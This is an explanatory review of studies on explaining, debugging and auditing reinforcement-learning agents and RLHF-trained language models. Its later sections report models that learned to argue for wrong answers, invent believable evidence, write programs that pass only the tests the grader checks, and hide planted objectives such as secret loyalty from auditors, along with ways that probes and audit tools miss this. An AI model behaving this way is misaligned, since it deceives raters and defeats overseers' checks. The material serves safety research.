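### Judging safe and unsafe agents

A trainer may understand an agent's goal and still not know when it will do something dangerous. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. In the unsafe version, an attacker replaced some of the agent's actions with harmful ones. The safe versions faced the same attack, but each had one of three kinds of protection, such as a second policy that took over when the risk was high.

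The researchers compared three explanations. The local one gave two numbers for an action at a risky moment: the task reward the agent could expect and how likely it was to run into something later. The global one was a graph that grouped similar situations, with arrows showing which actions led from one group to another. The combined one, xSRL, added the two numbers to the graph and, where the agent had a separate safety policy, marked whether each action served the task or safety.

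The 270 participants were students and people recruited online, and they had not trained the agent. Each saw one kind of explanation and one kind of protection, with 30 people in each of the nine combinations. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation, why it would do that, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also said whether a protected or an unprotected agent was safer.

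| | Local | Global | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about unsafe agents | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers about safe agents | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Picked the safer agent | 70% | 84% | 81% |

The last row is the average over the three kinds of protection. The combined explanation did no better than the graph alone on unsafe agents, and people with the graph alone were slightly better at picking the safer agent. The numbers that xSRL added therefore seem to have contributed little to people's judgements, although Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation was the most effective.

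Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. With local explanations of one protected agent, only 40% of people picked the safer agent, but 53% reported high confidence. With the graph of another, 90% picked the safer agent and 45% reported high confidence.

These results are weak evidence of how well people would spot an unsafe agent on their own. Everyone had first watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection, so they could have answered some of the questions from memory. No group saw the videos without an explanation. The study also can't separate hits from false alarms, because people had to choose between one safe and one unsafe agent. A trainer judging a single agent could reject a safe one or accept an unsafe one, and these mistakes have different consequences.

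The graphs were not very faithful, either. They correctly predicted 63% of the original agent's actions, 43% of its actions under attack, and 32% to 34% of the protected agents' actions. Yet people answered questions about the protected agents more accurately. A graph that was usually wrong about an agent's individual moves could therefore still give people a good general idea of whether the agent was safe.

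### Finding decisions that someone had changed

The results in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) include false alarms. Its system, LangXRL, hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. It links these effects over several moments to find what most influenced a decision and what the decision affected most. It then fills in a template, for example to say that the car saw a pedestrian moving right and braked to avoid them. Users can also edit what the agent saw and see how its behaviour changes.

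Seven developers who worked with reinforcement learning used LangXRL and an older method to look for faults in simulated cars and in units from the strategy game StarCraft II. The older method was trained to imitate explanations written by people who watched an agent. In each task, the researchers had replaced ten of the agents' decisions with others.

In the driving task, the developers made 94 reports with LangXRL and found 61 of the 70 planted faults (87.1%), with ten planted for each developer. Other practitioners reviewed the remaining 33 reports and judged 27 to be real faults and six to be false alarms. Wu and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 18.2%, which is six of those 33 reports. As a share of all 94 reports, the rate is 6.4%.

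With the older method, the developers found 66.2% of the planted faults, and the false-alarm rate was 30.7%. Something is slightly wrong with the first figure, because no whole number out of 70 gives 66.2%, but the difference between the methods is still large. When the researchers corrected the decisions that developers had reported with LangXRL, the cars' success rate rose from 20.6% to 62.3%.

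LangXRL had an interactive display, while the older method came as plain text, so LangXRL's better result could be due to the display, the explanations or both. The test also had only seven developers. The reviewers who judged the extra reports had to rely on their own opinion of what a sensible decision was.

How the researchers made the faults is a bigger problem for a trainer. They replaced some of the agent's decisions with ones that did not come from its policy, so the new decisions often did not match what the agent was responding to. One developer described looking for this mismatch as a sign of a fault, for example when the system highlighted a unit's low health but the unit attacked. A learned fault might show no such mismatch. If a dog has learned to ignore green cells, the explanation that it walked straight ahead to reach the yellow cell fits both its policy and its behaviour.

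This is also why the 87% can't be compared with the 23% of faults that Khanna and colleagues' participants found in the Tug of War agent. Those participants were not developers, and the kinds of errors they were looking for came from the agent itself.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair it leads to

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that someone can fix it. Gyevnar and Towers' debugging measures all test whether people can predict or identify something, and none tests whether the agent gets better. To test this, Rachum and colleagues propose EvalXRL, a benchmark in which a coding model uses an explanation method to repair a deliberately broken agent. They published the design in August 2026 and left the pilot to a later paper. No results appear to have come out by early December.

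In each test, the coding model gets the broken agent, its source code and a package with one explanation method, including instructions and tools. It can run the method, form an idea of what is wrong, run the method again with different settings, and retrain the agent. It does not have to say what the fault was. A separate program that the coding model cannot alter then measures how well the repaired agent performs:

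$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the broken agent's performance, $P_{\text{post}}$ is its performance after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of an agent without the fault. The clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the broken agent earns 40 points, the repaired one 85 and the clean one 100, the score is 45/60, or 0.75.

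A capable coding model might repair the agent without any explanation, so the first control gives it the same information and tools but no explanation method. The main result is how much higher a method scores than this control. If the control scores 0.60 in the example, the difference is only 0.15. The second control gives the coding model a plain description of the fault. This sets a rough upper limit, although Rachum and colleagues expect some repairs to fail even then, because fixing a fault takes more than knowing what it is. They plan to repeat each combination of method and fault at least six times.

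Several of the planned faults affect an agent on a small grid with treasures and pits. One makes the agent give too little weight to future rewards, so it collects small treasures nearby. Another cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. Others occur in a simulated data centre, where a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high or an agent trained in summer weather has to work in winter.

Rachum and colleagues predict that, for at least one fault, at least one explanation method will lead to a worse repair than no method. They expect this when an explanation confidently points to something that is true but is not the cause. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that the short-sighted agent looks mostly at small treasures. The coding model could then waste its effort on how the agent sees treasures when the fault lies in how it values the future. They will test this prediction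 with the unclipped score, because the clipped score would hide a repair that left the agent worse than before. In the example, a repair that reduced the agent's performance to 25 points would score −0.25.

They also expect different methods to help with different faults. If so, even a fair comparison will not produce a single ranking, and someone choosing a method will need some idea of what might be wrong.

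The scores will depend partly on how well the researchers package each method, and the coding model may have learned about common faults in training. Text may also be easier for the model to use than pictures, while the reverse may be true for a person. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare the model's judgements with those of about twelve people with programming experience. They think a method that fails with the model is unlikely to help a person, but one that succeeds would still need to be tested with people.

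The benchmark is less like the situation of a trainer who has rated or compared an agent's behaviour. Someone reading the source code could notice that a large treasure is worth only 1.5, but reading code would not show them that a reward model had learned the wrong thing from a person's comparisons. The benchmark also needs a correct score to measure the repair. For an agent trained from human feedback, that score would have to come from the trainer's own judgement of how the repaired agent behaves, preferably in situations not used in the repair.

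## Language models trained from human ratings

A language model is also a policy. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model on those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

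The people who taught a robot arm to assemble a chair could watch it try again after each correction, but someone who rates a language model usually can't watch it try again after each rating. On ChatbotArena, a website later renamed LMArena, users type a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A developer may then train a reward model on many users' votes. The voters never see the reward model, and the developers who check the finished language model may not know why anyone voted as they did.

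### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from ChatbotArena votes. A third model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs, using two or three simple tests of their own.

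Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long, but only three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. None of these people had trained the models or knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

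| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models at either task, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first reading condition, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so the errors were not due to less effort. Some of those programs passed every test that the student wrote but failed most of the full set. The programs were also harder to read. In the reading task, the trained models argued more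 consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a network's internal activity. Such probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than guessing on the new models. A method that finds faults researchers introduce deliberately may therefore miss faults that develop unintentionally during training.

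Later work cast doubt on how the reading models came to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. Using the language model GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive any of the passage. Under these conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

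Chandna and colleagues repeated the ChatbotArena version with a newer model, full passages and a prompt that let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the older model or the prompt also contributed. They did not repeat the other reading condition or the study with people. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

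Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the raters' information is realistic. Real raters do often lack the time to check a long source. The error rates still validly measure how people judged these particular models, but they don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The reading models resemble the robot that held its gripper in front of the camera, because in both cases the reward came from a judge who had too little information.

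### What the raters' choices reward

Developers can look for problems in the ratings before training a model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to summarise thousands of choices in plain language.

The program first turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few learned features, then describes each difference using about four of its 32 features. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the program drops descriptions that don't match the feature.

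The last step estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature is in answer A than in answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Without the length term, the program's results could show a preference for long answers as a preference for something that long answers often contain. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, the one with one standard deviation more of the feature wins 62% of the time.

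Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven sets of ratings. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 31 percentage points, while using headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. In HH-RLHF, another widely used set, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance by 14 points. Developers often mix such sets, so a reward model may be trained on ratings that conflict about when to refuse.

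The features also show what a model can't learn from a set of ratings. Raters can express a preference only about something that differs between the answers they compare. In one set, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, so raters could choose between, for example, optimism and criticism. Developers can check for such differences before paying for ratings.

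Some raters had written down why they chose one answer in a pair, and the program had not seen these reasons. A language model compared the reasons with the features the program had found in the same pair, and matched 60.4% of them to at least one feature. The match rate was 33.3% for features picked at random from those absent in the pair. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted people's choices, and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful. Nobody tested whether the descriptions helped a developer find a fault they would otherwise have missed.

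But the descriptions did lead Movva and colleagues to relabel examples in which LMArena users had voted against refusing harmful requests. Relabelling them improved the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% without reducing overall performance.

The features achieve about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing when used to predict people's choices. They are only correlated with those choices, so raters may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany a feature. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics, programming and other questions with a correct answer, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The method would therefore probably not reveal a preference for convincing wrong answers, which was the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

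### Changing one property of an answer

A description of the ratings doesn't show what the reward model learned from them. One can find that out by changing a single property of an answer and seeing how the score changes. It is difficult to change only one property of a text, because a language model asked to make a review more positive may also correct its spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every answer twice. Suppose a reward model ignores whether a film review is positive or negative but takes off a point for typing errors:

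| Version of the review | Opinion | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 3 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 4 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the reward model gives an extra point for a positive opinion. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because neither has typing errors. For an answer $y$ that starts without the property, RATE calculates

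$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\text{Re}(y,1)$ is the answer rewritten to have the property, and a 0 means rewriting it to remove the property. For answers that already have the property, the program removes it first and then puts it back. The average over many answers estimates how much the property itself affects the reward.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the property's effect. If the rewriting model made positive reviews longer than negative ones, for example, RATE would count a preference for length as a preference for positive opinions.

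People can read the rewrites to check that the intended property changed, but unintended changes are harder to notice. Reber and colleagues tested whether RATE estimates effects correctly and whether simpler methods give different answers, but not whether anyone could use the estimates to find or repair a fault. A developer also has to think of a property before testing it, much as the demonstrator in Mahmud and colleagues' car example had to think of asking about dogs.

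*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest the properties. Given two answers with different rewards, the model lists concrete properties that might explain the difference. A program tests each suggestion by adding the property to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The model then learns to prefer suggestions that passed both tests over those that did not.

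For one reward model, this training raised the share of suggestions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. The share was 36% for GPT-4o without special training and 21% for an older method with a fixed list of properties. For the two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The explainers clearly learned something, but more than half of their suggestions still failed at least one test.

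Suggestions passed or failed based on the reward model's own scores, so no person judged this part of the result. He and colleagues also rewrite each answer only once, so their result may have the problem that RATE was designed to avoid. Requiring both tests helps a little, because a rewriter that always polishes the text would make it easier to raise a score by adding something but harder to lower one by removing something.

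He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward model. They collected properties that raised the reward but seemed irrelevant to quality, added them to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. They report that this made the reward model harder to exploit and largely preserved its general ability to judge answers.

### Working backwards from the trained model

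People outside the company that trained a language model may not have access to its reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a form of inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct a reward by comparing the language model's answers before and after RLHF.

For each prompt, the program collects one answer from the trained model and $K$ answers from the earlier one. A new network gives each answer $\tau_i$ a score $R(\tau_i)$ and learns to pick out the trained model's answer, using the probability

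$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

If the trained model's answer scores 3 and two earlier answers score 1 each, the probability of picking the right one is 0.79. With only one earlier answer, the formula for this probability is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the change in the model replaces a person's choice.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into a sum of separate features. To find the features behind a known problem, such as padding answers, the program compares each feature's average contribution on examples of the problem with its usual contribution. It flags a feature if that average is more than two standard deviations above normal and the feature raises the reward on those examples. Suppose a feature normally adds 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds an average of 0.9 on padded answers. The program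 flags it because 0.9 is three standard deviations above normal.

Beigi and colleagues tried this on three known problems, including overlong answers and excessive refusals. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and when the flagged features identified an answer as faulty, it was faulty more than 90% of the time. They then retrained the models in several ways, for example by ignoring the flagged features or subtracting them from the reward. This reduced the problems and kept the models' other abilities within 3% of their original level.

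These figures measure how well the program worked, not whether a person could find a fault by reading the list of features. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, so even a good reconstruction may be wrong about what RLHF rewarded. Because the method learns from what RLHF changed, it would tend to miss a fault that the model already had. The need for examples is the biggest limitation for a developer who does not yet know what is wrong.

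### Searching for a planted aim

An auditing exercise tests this harder situation, in which investigators know that something may be wrong but not what. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a language model that the researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models, including by exploiting those models' errors. The teams had not trained the language model and did not know its aim. Three teams found it. The fourth did not, and was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, though one team is too few to show how much that access mattered. Rachum and colleagues credit the paper as the source of the format, which they borrow for their planned benchmark, EvalXRL.

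In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with a language model so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The combinations made 56 models.

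The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
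| Starting the model's answer for it, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools, with prompts the investigator wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the network's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the network. They worked because a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, which the investigator failed to do by itself. Tools that did look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva's and Beigi's methods also use, gave little benefit in any group. Rachum and colleagues cite a similar result from Pando, another 2026 benchmark, in which most tools that looked inside the network did no better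 than ordinary prompting with the same budget.

Some tools did well when Sheshadri and colleagues checked their output for evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the investigator did no better with these tools than without them. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or saw the evidence without working out what it meant. The students who had to navigate the Tug of War agent's search tree on their own had similar difficulties.

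The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. Tools of this kind helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Models trained on people's ratings learn from judgements of particular answers, so the results for models trained on documents may overstate how well the tools would work on them.

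The exercise made success easier for the investigator in other ways. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't include false alarms about models without one, and one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. People might use the same tools better or worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Asking the model about itself

People can also ask a language model to describe its own behaviour, which is easier than running an audit. But nothing in ordinary training makes the description match the behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which stated that it would not respond to requests that involve discrimination, but argued that people should ignore non-Western thinkers when someone asked it to.

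One method trains a language model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does. The model answers a request and, in a separate conversation, describes how it handles requests of that kind. A scoring program then measures how well the description predicts the answer. The training can change the descriptions, the behaviour, or both.

Pres and colleagues first tried this with imaginary coins, because a program can check descriptions of them exactly. The model learned to produce series of heads and tails for 100 coins, each with its own bias. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" gets a better score than "this coin is fair", because that result is more probable if the first description is true.

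For half of the coins, the model had also learned to state the bias. For the rest it had seen only flips, and at first its statements about their biases were poor. Training that compared its statements about 40 of these coins with its own flips improved its statements about ten others that it had not practised describing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average, the agreement between its statements and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Training on the true biases of the 40 coins instead gave a similar score, 0.62.

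Pres and colleagues then studied requests that a model might refuse, using a panel of language-model judges, each following a different moral philosophy, to decide whether an answer fitted the stated rule. After training on 756 examples, another language model used the rules to predict which new requests the model would refuse, and its success rate rose from 36% to 92%. When they instead trained the model's behaviour to fit the rules, its failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it did not refuse many more harmless ones.

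A language model, not a person, made these predictions. The rules are short and in plain English, so people could probably use them too, but this hasn't been tested. A rule can also predict a model's refusals without giving the real reason for them.

The training compares descriptions with behaviour only on the requests that developers include. If a model misbehaves in a rare situation that nobody thought to include, its description could remain wrong about that situation. Training can also make descriptions less accurate, as it did when Sheshadri and colleagues taught their models to hide behaviours they still had. A developer who wants to rely on a model's account of itself would therefore need to know how the model was trained to describe itself.

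### Whether the checks would find a problem

Companies already have to decide whether to trust models that nobody can fully interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's Claude models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed faults that affect their behaviour in every situation, citing experience with earlier models, what is known about the training, and tests of the models' behaviour. It argues separately that faults that appear only in certain situations have low expected harm. The report lists as limitations that such faults may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

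METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to the safeguards or the training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

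Jurkovic and colleagues started working with Anthropic before it published an update on its arrangements for independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes. They expect later reviews to follow different terms. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text, but they say it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.
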